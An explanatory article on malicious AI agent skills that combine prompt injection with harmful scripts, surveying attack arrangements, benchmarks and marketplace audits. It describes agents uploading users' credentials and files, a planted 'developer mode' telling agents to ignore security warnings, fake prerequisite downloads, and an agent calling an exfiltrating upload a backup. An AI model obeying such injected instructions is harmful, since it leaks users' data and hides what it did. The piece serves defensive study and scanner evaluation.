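# Agent skills that combine prompt injection with malicious code, and why text scanners and code scanners each miss them

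## What an agent skill contains and how an agent runs it

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task. An AI agent here means a program in which a large language model reads files, runs commands and calls other software on a user's behalf. Examples include Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and OpenClaw, a personal agent with its own public skill registry, ClawHub. People write skills to avoid explaining the same procedure twice, and they share them much as programmers share code libraries.

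Using a shared skill carries the usual risk of running something a stranger wrote. The skill's folder contains prose that a language model follows and may also contain code that the computer executes, so an attacker can put malicious content in either part or split it between them.

### The folder

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines the open format that Claude Code and Codex both follow. The only required file is SKILL.md. It opens with a short block of labeled fields, which must include a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow as ordinary formatted text, with no rules about structure. Authors can add a scripts folder for executable code, a references folder for further documentation, an assets folder for templates and images, and any other files they like.

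Anthropic's Claude Code documentation includes a harmless example skill called codebase-visualizer, which has two files. SKILL.md contains instructions for the agent to run the other file, a script called visualize.py, when the user wants an overview of a project. The script goes through the project's directories and writes a web page with a collapsible file tree, the size of each file and a bar chart of file types. It uses only Python's built-in libraries, so the user has nothing else to install.

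### Where skills come from

Installing a skill means putting its folder where the agent looks for skills. A Claude Code user can save codebase-visualizer in a personal skills directory, which makes it available in every project. Codex has a built-in installer that can download skills from other people's repositories. According to *Skills for Codex*, from the marketplace skills.sh, the marketplace's command-line tool places SKILL.md files in the user's repository, and the agent can use them from the next session.

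A developer can also acquire a skill without choosing it. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) points out that Claude Code loads skills from a directory inside the project. Anyone who clones a repository and tells Claude Code to trust it therefore gets whatever skills the repository contains, including those in nested folders, which load only when Claude Code works in those folders.

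The public supply of skills is large, though nobody has a single figure for it. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports an early February 2026 scan of 3,984 skills, comprising everything available on ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. By June, *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counted over 64,000 skills on ClawHub and over 1.6 million on SkillsMP, another marketplace. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives October figures of at least 67,453 for ClawHub, over 963,000 for skills.sh and more than 2.27 million for SkillsMP.

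Zhao and colleagues think the platforms probably differ in how they collect and aggregate skills. Their totals also use different units. The ClawHub total counts the latest public version of each skill in a registry, while the SkillsMP total counts collected SKILL.md files. If a collector does not remove duplicates, a skill that fifty teams have copied into their own repositories could add fifty to a count of files but only one to a count of registry entries. A percentage of malicious skills is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which total is the denominator.

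### From description to running script

Agents load skills in stages to save space in the model's context, the text available to the model when it produces its next step.

At the start of a session, the agent puts only the name and description of each skill into the context. Agent Skills estimates that this takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex also adds the file's location and caps the whole list at roughly 2% of the context window. Claude Code allots 1% to the list. When many skills are installed, both agents cut descriptions to fit.

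The user then types "Visualize this codebase." The model compares the request with the descriptions in its list and finds a match, and the agent loads the full body of that skill's SKILL.md. The user can also call the skill by name. The format's recommended length for the body is under 5,000 tokens. In Claude Code, the body stays in the conversation, so its instructions can still affect work the user asks for later.

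The script has no effect until the model reads the instruction to run visualize.py and issues a shell command, the same kind a person would type into a terminal. Python then executes the file, which prints the location of the finished page and opens it in a browser.

The skill format does not require the agent to read visualize.py before running it. Supporting files load only when a task needs them, and the agent can run a program without loading its source code into the context. A model can therefore follow a sensible-looking instruction to run a file it has never read.

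### What the script can reach

Unless something restricts its access, the script runs with the permissions of the user who started the agent. The University of Vermont warns that Claude Code has no file restrictions by default, so a shell command it runs can access protected data and authentication keys on the machine. Datadog Security Labs lists GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, package registry access and single sign-on sessions among the things commonly accessible on a developer's computer.

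Two controls can narrow this access. Approval determines whether a command may start, and a sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system, that limits what a running command can access. The agents combine these controls differently.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. When it is on, sandboxed commands can write only to the working directory and need approval to reach each new network domain. They can still read almost anything. Under the defaults in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, that includes SSH keys and the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their credentials, unless the user blocks those locations.

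That leaves approval as the main safeguard. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user must approve any shell command that could modify the system, while read-only commands run without a prompt. From version 2.1.283 on, however, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode, where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic says the classifier blocks actions such as downloading and executing code or sending sensitive data to outside addresses by default. It allows read-only web requests and the installation of dependencies that a project declares. Anthropic cautions that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

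A skill's author can use the optional allowed-tools field, still experimental in the open format, to name tools that the agent may use without asking. In Claude Code, this permission lasts for the turn that invokes the skill. The field can be limited to one bundled script, but a careless or hostile author can request every shell command, which is why Anthropic tells users to review the field in any skill that comes with a repository.

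Codex is more restricted by default. It runs with network access off, inside an operating-system sandbox that typically confines it to the current workspace, and with an approval policy. Users can remove these limits with a setting that OpenAI calls "danger-full-access".

Suppose someone altered visualize.py so that it also sent the user's SSH keys to a server. In a default Codex session, the script would have no network access. In a default Claude Code session, the outcome would depend on whether the classifier flagged the command, and a command to run visualize.py looks the same whichever version of the file is on disk. Anthropic also distinguishes approval, which relies on a judgment made before the command runs, from a sandbox, which restricts the command even if it does more than its name suggests.

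Most of the early reports of malicious skills were about the agent OpenClaw. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe personal agents of this type as high-value targets because they have access to credentials, proprietary code, file systems and online services. Some of their skills also run unsupervised, which makes an approval prompt of little use because no one is there to read it. One skill that the researchers examined, from the site moltbook.com, runs this way every few hours.

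### What sets the code off

Skills resemble software packages, the reusable bundles of code that programmers download from registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Attackers have abused those registries for years, and some have reused their code in skills. Guo and colleagues found a PyPI package with a reverse shell in its setup file, which is code that connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and gives the attacker a command line on it. They also found a skill called math-calculator whose script contained functionally identical code with a different target address.

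Skills and packages differ in what triggers their code. A package's code usually runs when the user installs it or when another program imports it, and the same package on the same machine starts the same code each time. Copying math-calculator into a skills folder doesn't run its code. The script runs only when a user asks for something that matches the skill's description and a language model decides to follow the instruction to run it.

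An agent may carry out a skill's malicious instructions or refuse them. Datadog Security Labs tested Clawsights, a skill it had found in the wild that offers to rank people on a leaderboard of Claude Code users. Its instructions have the agent fetch the user's GitHub access token and upload it along with a usage report. The researchers redirected the upload to their own domain and changed nothing else. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, recognized the theft and refused. Opus 4.7, a later model, consistently carried out the instructions in their runs without identifying the problem. Datadog treats this as an observation about one setup, which seems right, but it shows that one refusal is weak evidence of how a later model, or even the same model in a different configuration, will behave.

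The model normally decides whether to run a skill's commands, but Claude Code has one exception. An author can mark a shell command in SKILL.md so that Claude Code runs it first and inserts the output into the text that the model will read. Anthropic's harmless example inserts the latest changes to a project for the model to summarize. Datadog rewrote Clawsights to use this feature, together with a broad allowed-tools grant. The rewritten version sent the token off the machine before the model had read any of the skill, and the model then said it would not execute it.

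Claude Code checks these commands against the user's permission rules, and outside auto mode it abandons the skill if a command lacks approval. But the skill's own allowed-tools field can grant that approval. Organizations can turn off the feature in their managed settings.

### Prompt injection and code injection

Code injection in a skill means placing malicious executable code in its scripts or in the code blocks of SKILL.md. Math-calculator is an example. Its program causes the harm, and the surrounding text only has to get that program to run.

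Prompt injection means writing text that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of serving its user. For example, an attacker could leave codebase-visualizer's script untouched and add one sentence to SKILL.md telling the agent to copy the project's stored passwords into the finished page. The agent would do this with tools it already has.

Guo and colleagues distinguish fifteen malicious behaviors. Either a skill's text or its code can deliver nine of them, including credential theft, ransomware and malware installation. The other six target the agent's own reasoning, for instance by replacing its assigned role or inserting false content into its answers, and in their classification only text can deliver these.

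Prompt injection is harder to recognize in a skill than in an email or a web page. Emails and web pages are material for the agent to read, so a passage that gives orders to an AI model is out of place there, and a filter can treat the order itself as the warning sign. Skills, however, are meant to contain instructions. OpenAI advises skill authors to write imperative steps, and Agent Skills recommends step-by-step instructions. Legitimate skills tell an agent to run programs, read configuration files, install dependencies and contact outside services. A filter that flags text for instructing the agent would therefore flag every useful skill.

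Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a narrower test, which counts instructions as prompt injection only if they are hidden or deceptive and fall outside the skill's stated purpose. Examples include disguised text and a passage posing as a system message. This test is better but much harder to automate, because the scanner has to work out what the skill is for and whether each step serves that purpose, and the person who wrote the stated purpose may be the attacker. For example, an instruction to copy files to a remote server looks wrong in a calculator skill but normal in one described as a backup tool.

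### Measuring a scanner

Three numbers describe how well a scanner separates malicious skills from benign ones. Take an invented case of 100 skills, 10 of them malicious:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign skills that the scanner flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%.

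A scanner's precision depends heavily on how common malicious skills are in the collection. A scanner that catches 80% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones has a precision of 89% when the two kinds are equally common. If only 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, it flags 80 of them along with 990 harmless ones, and its precision falls to about 7%. Researchers mostly test on nearly even splits. Zhao and colleagues use 117 skills of each kind, and Guo and colleagues use 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign. A marketplace operator using the same scanner should expect a far worse ratio of real finds to false alarms. On a registry the size of ClawHub, a 10% false-positive rate would leave more than 6,000 harmless skills for someone to review by hand.

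## How a malicious skill divides its attack between instructions and code

An attacker who publishes a malicious skill needs to get harmful code onto the victim's computer and have the agent run it. One part of the skill can do both jobs, or the attacker can split them between the instructions and the scripts so that each looks like something an honest author might have written.

Guo and colleagues write a skill as a pair, S = (M, C), where M is the document SKILL.md and C is the set of executable scripts. They sort malicious skills into three attack vectors by where the attack is. Code injection is in C or in a code block inside M, and prompt injection is in M. In a mixed attack, the agent follows an instruction in M to prepare something, such as a file, and a script in C uses it to complete the harmful action.

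Their mixed category is narrow. If a skill's text simply calls a bundled script that steals data, the attack needs both parts, but it fits their definition of code injection because the malicious code is in C. Either label leaves the attack equally hard to spot for someone who reads only the text. For judging scanners, it makes more sense to call an attack mixed whenever its author divides the steps between instructions and code. Published research describes four such arrangements.

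### Text that calls a harmful script

In the simplest arrangement, a bundled script does the harm and a sentence in SKILL.md has the agent run it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of pptx_skill, which helps users create and edit PowerPoint presentations. Most of its SKILL.md is real guidance on that task. In the procedure for editing an existing presentation, step 5 runs a bundled Python script that packs the edited material back into a presentation file. Step 6, marked mandatory, runs another bundled script, file_backup.py, on the result.

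The backup script is about a dozen lines long. It opens whatever file the agent names, sends the contents to a fixed outside server and prints the server's reply. If a user asks the agent to correct a figure in a confidential sales presentation, the agent edits the slide, packs the file and uploads the whole presentation to that server.

The text alone shows little sign of an attack. Making a backup after an edit is sensible, step 6 has the same form as the harmless step before it, and the instruction doesn't mention a server. The script does reveal the upload, but many legitimate programs upload files, and whether this upload does damage depends on which file the script receives. Zhao and colleagues point out that a scanner that treated every outgoing transfer as malicious would produce false alarms on legitimate skills. The theft becomes visible only when someone connects the two files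 and sees that the script uploads the user's own document. Zhao and colleagues' scanner traces this connection.

The malicious pptx_skill that Zhao and colleagues describe is a research sample, although they introduce it as one they encountered while analyzing real-world skills. They cite the code repository of Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), who created the sample for *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* by adding the backup instruction and the script to the PowerPoint skill that Anthropic publishes.

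The upload server's name contains the word "skillject". *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name, but it is by a different group and came out about four months after the PowerPoint experiment. The match is probably a coincidence, since "skill" and "inject" combine easily. All three researchers who ran the experiment later worked on a benchmark with a similar name, *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026). Because the sample comes from a research experiment, it is good evidence that the arrangement works but not that criminals have used it.

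Schmotz and colleagues placed the altered skill in a project folder and asked Claude Code to change a slide. Whenever Claude Code asked for permission, they chose the option to allow the action and not ask again. Editing a slide takes several Python commands, so by the time the agent reached the backup step, the earlier approvals usually covered it. The upload then ran without a permission prompt, and the agent called it a backup in its closing summary.

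The same skill failed in Claude's web interface, which allowed outgoing traffic only to package managers. The researchers then changed the attack so that the agent's answer included a link containing a password from the presentation. Opening the link would leak the password.

They also found that the upload code worked from inside SKILL.md, without a separate script. Moving it into a script attracted less suspicion, because the user saw a command that runs file_backup.py instead of one that sends data to an unfamiliar address.

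### The same files in a cloud backup skill

Now suppose that someone puts the same sentence and script into a skill whose description offers to save a copy of each edited presentation to a cloud service. The agent takes the same steps and the script sends the same data, but the user installed this skill because they wanted their files uploaded.

The upload may still be theft. A criminal could set up a fake backup service, and a real one could upload files that the user never meant to share. A reviewer would need to know who runs the server, whether the user agreed to send documents there and whether they are confidential. The skill's folder contains little of this information, and if the skill is malicious, the attacker wrote its description.

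Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues built this ambiguity into their benchmark. One of their test skills is the PowerPoint skill with an added instruction to back up every edited document to a "central server". The instruction includes the upload request itself, so the attack needs no script. The researchers wrote two alternative rules for the system prompt, the standing instructions an organization gives its agent. One authorizes backups to the central server, and the other prohibits file transfers to unapproved destinations.

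Uploading the file is part of the agent's job under the first rule but a security breach under the second, even though the skill is identical. A scanner that sees only the skill must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Better analysis of the text and code can't remove that error, but a scanner could reasonably flag the upload and let someone who knows the organization's rules decide.

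### Text that lowers the agent's caution

The PowerPoint attack works because nothing about the backup step looks alarming. An attacker with a more obviously harmful script can use the text to change how the agent reacts to it. Snyk (2026), a security company, describes this arrangement in its ToxicSkills study as a sequence of five steps:

1. The user installs a skill that contains a hidden prompt injection.
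2. The hidden text includes a false statement that the agent is in a developer mode, where security warnings are only test messages and it should ignore them.
3. A further instruction has the agent run a setup script, supposedly to turn on advanced features.
4. The script contains code that steals credentials.
5. The agent runs the script without a warning, because the hidden text has already disabled its caution.

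Each half of this attack is easier to recognize than its counterpart in pptx_skill. A script that collects credentials looks suspicious by itself, and so does a passage about ignoring security warnings, if the scanner finds where it is hidden. The attacker accepts a higher risk of detection in order to influence the agent. A scanner that reads only the script can still detect the theft, but it misses the text meant to stop the agent from objecting.

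Snyk argues that the combination makes malware "dramatically more effective" because the injected text prepares the agent to accept code it would normally reject. This is plausible, but the five steps are an illustration, and Snyk does not compare how agents treat the same script with and without the injected text.

A test in *SKILL-INJECT* comes closer to measuring the effect. The researchers placed a harmful instruction in the body of a skill and then, in a second version, also added a sentence to the skill's description. The description is a good place to influence an agent because it loads at the start of every session, even if, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes, the agent never uses the skill. Across three models, the added sentence raised the share of runs in which the agent carried out the instruction from 38.7% to 52.8%. The gain was even larger, at 17.6 percentage points,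 when a rule in the system prompt warned against the action. (These figures are from the paper's results table. Its prose gives a smaller average gain of 10.6 points.)

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence makes the harmful step seem like part of the skill's expected behavior. This is subtler than a false developer mode, so the result supports Snyk's general claim but does not test its specific example.

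### A fake prerequisite outside the package

An attacker can also leave the malware out of the skill altogether. In a prerequisites section of SKILL.md, the attacker presents the malware as a helper program the skill needs and explains how to download and run it. Guo and colleagues describe a skill called google-workspace that supposedly requires a program named openclaw-agent. The agent is supposed to download the program from an outside address as a password-protected archive, using a password included in the instructions.

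The method comes from phishing. Guo and colleagues compare the skill to an email that tells the recipient to install an urgent security update. The skill's author makes nearly the same request of an AI agent. Such requests are normal for agents because many legitimate skills also depend on other software.

The scripts in such a skill can be harmless, or there may be none. The malware is in the archive at the download address, outside both M and C in the pair S = (M, C), so a code scanner that examines the folder has no malicious program to find. The attacker can also replace the archive after a reviewer has checked it. Snyk notes that the password keeps automated scanners from inspecting the archive even if they download it.

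Snyk looks for clues in the text, such as downloads from unknown domains, software releases from unfamiliar GitHub accounts and archives that need a password. None of these proves an attack, but an honest author has little reason to put a required program in a password-protected archive and print the password next to the link.

This arrangement is also hard to classify. Guo and colleagues use google-workspace as their example of prompt injection, which makes sense because the attack is an instruction. Yet they count the large majority of the malicious skills they collected as code injection, even though most of those skills also use a fake prerequisite, possibly because a download command in a code block of SKILL.md meets their definition of code injection. By contrast, when Snyk ran its scanner on a skill posing as ClawHub's command-line tool, the scanner reported prompt injection, a suspicious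 download and malicious code for much the same passage. Studies that count prompt injection and code injection may therefore classify identical skills differently.

### A file that the text prepares for a script

Guo and colleagues call only the last arrangement "mixed". The agent follows the text instructions to prepare something that a script then uses to do the harm. They distinguish three versions, in which the agent downloads a file for the script, writes a configuration file for it, or fetches content that stays in memory. In each version, the script depends on material that the agent has not yet prepared when a scanner examines the package.

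Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, illustrate the problem with a skill that appears to help engineers troubleshoot remote access. It spreads the attack over three files:

| File | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| SKILL.md | An instruction for the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic information |
| config.yaml | The folder for the bundle, an upload address, and a command that copies the user's Amazon cloud credentials into the folder |
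| post.js | Code that reads the configuration, collects the contents of the folder and sends them to the upload address |

Support teams often ask for diagnostic bundles, so the instruction in SKILL.md looks normal. The script, post.js, looks like an ordinary uploader. It gets both the server address and the data from elsewhere, so it reveals even less than the PowerPoint script, file_backup.py, which contains its server's address.

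As Wang and colleagues say, no single file makes the full malicious purpose explicit, but config.yaml comes close. It contains both a credentials path and an upload address, and a careful reviewer would ask why a troubleshooting tool needs them. But the file is neither the instruction document nor a script, so it falls outside the pair S = (M, C), and a scanner built around that pair might never open it.

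An honest troubleshooting skill could have the same three files and carry out the same operations, but copy log files instead of credentials. A list of suspicious operations would be much the same for both skills, so it isn't enough to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that a scanner has to establish whether the data one step reads ends up in what a later step sends.

Guo and colleagues found that these mixed attacks are fairly easy to build, even though the agent has to complete the preparation before the script can do anything. They used a language model to generate malicious skills and ran each one with a real agent in an isolated environment. Of the mixed candidates, 91.9% worked, compared with 94.5% for code injection and 75.8% for prompt injection. The least successful mixed type, at 74.2%, tried to gain higher privileges on the machine.

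These percentages don't measure how often an agent falls for an attack. The researchers' system could rewrite a failed candidate up to three times, and the final result counted. For prompt injection, the researchers also accepted skills that the agent had recognized and refused, reasoning that the refusal confirmed the skill contained malicious content.

### How often agents obey

*SKILL-INJECT* measures more directly whether models obey malicious instructions. It adds such instructions to 23 skills and pairs them with ordinary user tasks, for a total of 202 combinations. It tests twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each inside its own company's coding agent (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI).

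Of the benchmark's 202 pairs, 76 use obvious injections, which an agent should never follow, such as instructions to delete the whole file system, encrypt the user's documents for ransom or send phishing emails to every contact. The other 126 pairs use contextual injections, like the backup instruction, which may be legitimate in one setting and harmful in another.

For obvious injections, the researchers report the following rates for eight of the models. The first column is the share of single runs in which the agent carried out the instruction. The second is the share of instructions that the agent carried out at least once when they were tried at five different positions in the skill file.

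| Model | Single run | At least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The columns use different sets of injections, 82 for the first and 36 for the second, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that an attacker who can try several versions of a skill will succeed more often than the single-run rates imply. The differences between models are large and don't follow size or general ability. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, was the most resistant, while the more capable Sonnet 4.5 followed the injected instructions nearly half the time.

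Contextual injections succeeded more often. When the system prompt contained no relevant rule, success rates ranged from 41.0% for Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. The paper's headline figure of up to 80% appears to come from this condition. That figure is hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, without a rule it is unclear whether an agent that makes the requested backup has done anything wrong.

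Rules helped only partly. In a comparison of three models, agents carried out the instruction in 46.8% of runs with no rule, 26.1% with a rule against the action, and 43.1% with a rule explicitly authorizing it. The agents therefore disobeyed some prohibitions and declined some approved work.

Most of these tests put the entire attack in the text, but a separate comparison covers divided attacks, in which the text calls a harmful script. Contextual injections succeeded in 71.8% of runs with a script and 53.8% with text alone. For obvious injections, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. The paper's text gives an average increase of more than 30 percentage points, but the reported rates differ by 18 and 9 points, which are the safer numbers to use. In many cases the model ran the script without checking it first. Moving the harmful part into a script may therefore help an attacker both by leaving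 less for a text scanner to find and by making the agent more likely to comply.

Attacks found in the wild seem to succeed less often than those in the benchmark. Jia and colleagues ran malicious skills from public sources on four agents and found that only a small fraction of the embedded instructions worked. The agents refused or ignored most of them, often because the harmful purpose was plain or the instruction had little to do with the task. *SKILL-INJECT* predicts, however, that a determined attacker could exceed its success rates by tailoring an instruction to one task and one model.

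All the *SKILL-INJECT* figures describe models available by February 2026. Later models may resist better or, like Opus 4.7 in Datadog's Clawsights test, worse.

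## What has been found in public skill marketplaces

Since early 2026, security companies and academic researchers have searched public marketplaces for malicious skills. The share they reported as malicious ranges from one in six hundred to one in eight, depending on where and how they looked. Most of the malicious skills use a fake prerequisite to deliver ordinary malware, and most came from a handful of publishers.

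### The main audits

The first large wave of malicious skills reached ClawHub around the start of February 2026 and became known as the ClawHavoc campaign. OpenSourceMalware, a threat-research team, documented more than 30 skills aimed at users of Claude Code and OpenClaw. VirusTotal, Google's service for checking files with many antivirus engines at once, reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills on 2 February in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). Guo and colleagues report that the security team Antiy CERT counted 1,184 malicious skills in a coordinated campaign on ClawHub.

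Koi Security audited 2,857 ClawHub entries and reported 341 malicious ones. Zhao and colleagues cite this figure but do not describe how Koi confirmed each case. They add that later reports put the number above 824 as the registry grew past 10,700 skills.

Academic researchers have also searched beyond ClawHub. For *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two sites that index skills in public GitHub repositories. The skills they confirmed as malicious became MaliciousAgentSkillsBench, a dataset that other researchers use to test scanners.

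| Source | Skills searched | Date of data | Reported malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 on ClawHub | Early 2026 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | 3,984, mainly on ClawHub | Early February 2026 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on skills.rest and SkillsMP | January 2026 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 on ClawHub | 20 April 2026 | 627 | 0.95% |
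| Guo and colleagues | No fixed sample | First half of 2026 | 703 | None |

The teams used different procedures to decide whether a skill was malicious, and Liu and colleagues had the strictest. They searched each skill for 14 suspicious patterns, using text matching for code and a language model for instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran every candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake keys and passwords, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake credentials to an outside address. Two researchers then reviewed each of these independently and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

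Zhao and colleagues' scanner produced 2,473 candidates. They also ran these, but based the final decision on manual review, which confirmed 627.

At Snyk, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned the skills and then checked flagged ones by hand, but they didn't have time to review all of them, so their count of 76 malicious skills is a minimum. The incomplete review largely explains why their share is so far below Koi's, even though both teams searched ClawHub at about the same time. Snyk's scan found 534 skills that triggered at least one critical-level detector. If all of them were malicious, the share would be 13.4%, slightly above Koi's.

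Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills. They began with published reports, searched for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted skills from the histories of code repositories. Two researchers reviewed each skill. The collection is useful for studying what attackers do, but it can't be used to estimate what share of a marketplace is malicious.

Security vendors have published larger totals. The antivirus company ESET scanned nearly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and classified more than 3,000 as malicious and more than 25,000 as suspicious, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). ESET's count of malicious skills rose fivefold between March and May, from about 600, mostly because it scanned more skills. The number scanned rose fifteenfold over the same period, from 60,000,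 so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%.

Acronis, another security company, identified more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills posing as utilities. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) lists trojans, cryptocurrency miners and information stealers among their payloads.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes the third part of the company's series, published in October, as an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. Submitted skills aren't a random sample of a marketplace, so even an exact count of the malicious ones would not give the rate of malicious skills on ClawHub.

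Adding these totals together would be a mistake, because Guo and colleagues built their collection partly from other teams' findings and several audits covered the same registry. For example, the publisher zaycv appears in both Snyk's results and those of Zhao and colleagues.

### What Snyk's 36% measures

Snyk's ToxicSkills study found at least one security flaw, of any kind or severity, in 1,467 skills, or 36.82% of its sample. The post's headline, "Snyk Finds Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads", wrongly presents these figures as the rate of prompt injection and the number of malicious payloads. Many of the flaws are careless or risky design in skills not written as attacks. The most common flaw on ClawHub, at 17.7%, was reading third-party material, such as web pages or forum posts, in which someone else could plant instructions.

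Snyk's prompt-injection detector flagged 2.6% of ClawHub skills, or about 100, and none of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. There were 76 confirmed malicious payloads.

*Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the scan described in the post, reports that 0.7% of ClawHub skills contain hardcoded secrets, such as passwords written directly into the instructions. The post gives 10.9%, another figure to avoid. That is the report's rate for suspicious downloads, and it was probably copied from the wrong row.

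### The 91% figure

All 76 of Snyk's confirmed malicious skills triggered its malicious-code detector, and 69 of them (91%) also triggered its prompt-injection detector. Snyk presents this as a convergence of the two kinds of attack. The 91% is the most direct published figure on how often real attackers combine them, but Snyk's method probably overstates how common the combination is.

One reason is that the 76 skills came from those that Snyk's own detectors had flagged. A malicious skill that set off no detector, perhaps one with an innocuously worded backup step, could not enter the sample. If the reviewers chose among flagged skills without favoring any kind of alert, leaving out the undetected skills can't lower the share with a prompt-injection alert, and may raise it. For example, if the detectors together caught only half of all malicious skills, a result of 91% would imply that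 the prompt-injection detector caught 91% of that half, or about 46% of all malicious skills.

The 100% figure for malicious code may be even less informative. If the reviewers chose skills that had malicious-code alerts, every skill they confirmed would have had such an alert by definition. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't say which alerts they used to choose skills for review.

The detectors also overlap. In Snyk's sample scan of the fake ClawHub command-line tool, the alerts for prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads all pointed to the same command, which was disguised in base64, an encoding that turns text into unreadable letters and digits.

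Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give instructions hidden in base64 and attempts to steal data as examples of prompt injection, but their definition of malicious code also covers data theft. One line of a SKILL.md file can therefore put a skill in both the 100% and the 91%. This double counting is probably common among the 76, because Snyk says that their malicious payloads were in their markdown instructions.

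Copies could also distort the figure. The researchers count a skill that reappears under a new name or author as a new skill, and they traced more than 40 skills with the same pattern to one publisher. They don't say how many of these are among the 76. If most are, one template could account for about half the sample.

The prompt-injection alerts may be correct. The disguised command in the sample scan is deceptive and runs hostile code. But an alert from each detector doesn't show that a skill has two cooperating parts, such as text that lowers the agent's caution and a script that then steals credentials. Snyk's reviewers confirmed that the 76 skills were malicious, but the 91% figure comes from counting alerts within that group.

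### Whether "install this first" counts as prompt injection

Guo and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, describing prompt injection as nearly absent from their 703 skills. Of those skills, 607 (86.3%) use a fake prerequisite and 609 deliver malware. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* similarly reports that many skills in the February wave looked clean but instructed the agent to download and run a program from elsewhere.

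Much of the disagreement comes from whether fake prerequisites are counted as prompt injection. If they all were, at least 86% of Guo and colleagues' collection would contain prompt injection, which is close to Snyk's 91%. Without them, little would remain beyond the 12 skills (1.7%) that Guo and colleagues class as attacks on the agent's own reasoning and goals.

Both labels are defensible. An agent that installs the program is following an attacker's instruction at its user's expense, which fits the ordinary meaning of prompt injection. But the instruction doesn't try to change the agent's rules or goals, and it would work equally well on a person. Guo and colleagues describe the prerequisite as something "the user or agent must install first". If the user reads the page and installs the program by hand, the attacker has fooled a person rather than manipulated an agent.

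Liu and colleagues' data show how much the choice of definition can matter within one collection. They labeled every suspicious element in their 157 skills and counted which kinds appeared together. Downloading and running an outside script was the most widespread, in 118 skills. It appeared alongside two kinds of manipulative text:

| Text found with a remote script | Skills | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
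| Instruction override: text that tries to supersede the user's or system's instructions | 8 | 5% |
| Behavior manipulation: subtler wording that steers the agent toward unsafe actions | 79 | 50% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize the overlap of 8, which is far smaller than chance would produce. They conclude that attackers fall into two groups: "Data Thieves", who rely on remote scripts and stolen credentials, and "Agent Hijackers", who try to take control of the agent's decisions. But a researcher who counted any manipulative wording as prompt injection could report that half of the same skills combine prompt injection with hostile code.

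One family in the dataset uses such wording to support an attack without overriding anything. Its 85 skills impersonate well-known brands and are all built from the same template. The text tells users that their credentials are never transmitted, while the setup procedure downloads and runs a script from an outside server. The reassurance would make sense in an honest skill, and here it makes the setup step easier to accept.

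In this dataset, the code itself is also often in the instruction file. Of the 632 suspicious elements that Liu and colleagues labeled, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in script files. The four categories of manipulative text and hidden instructions make up just 33.1% of the total, so at least half of all the elements were in SKILL.md but were something else, such as a download command or credential harvesting.

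The evidence indicates that malicious skills commonly use written instructions to get hostile code running, and that the code is often in SKILL.md itself or at an address it gives. The audits offer much less evidence that attackers commonly split an attack between the text and a bundled script, as in the PowerPoint and diagnostic examples. Those attacks may be rare, or the audits may be missing them.

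### A few publishers behind most of the skills

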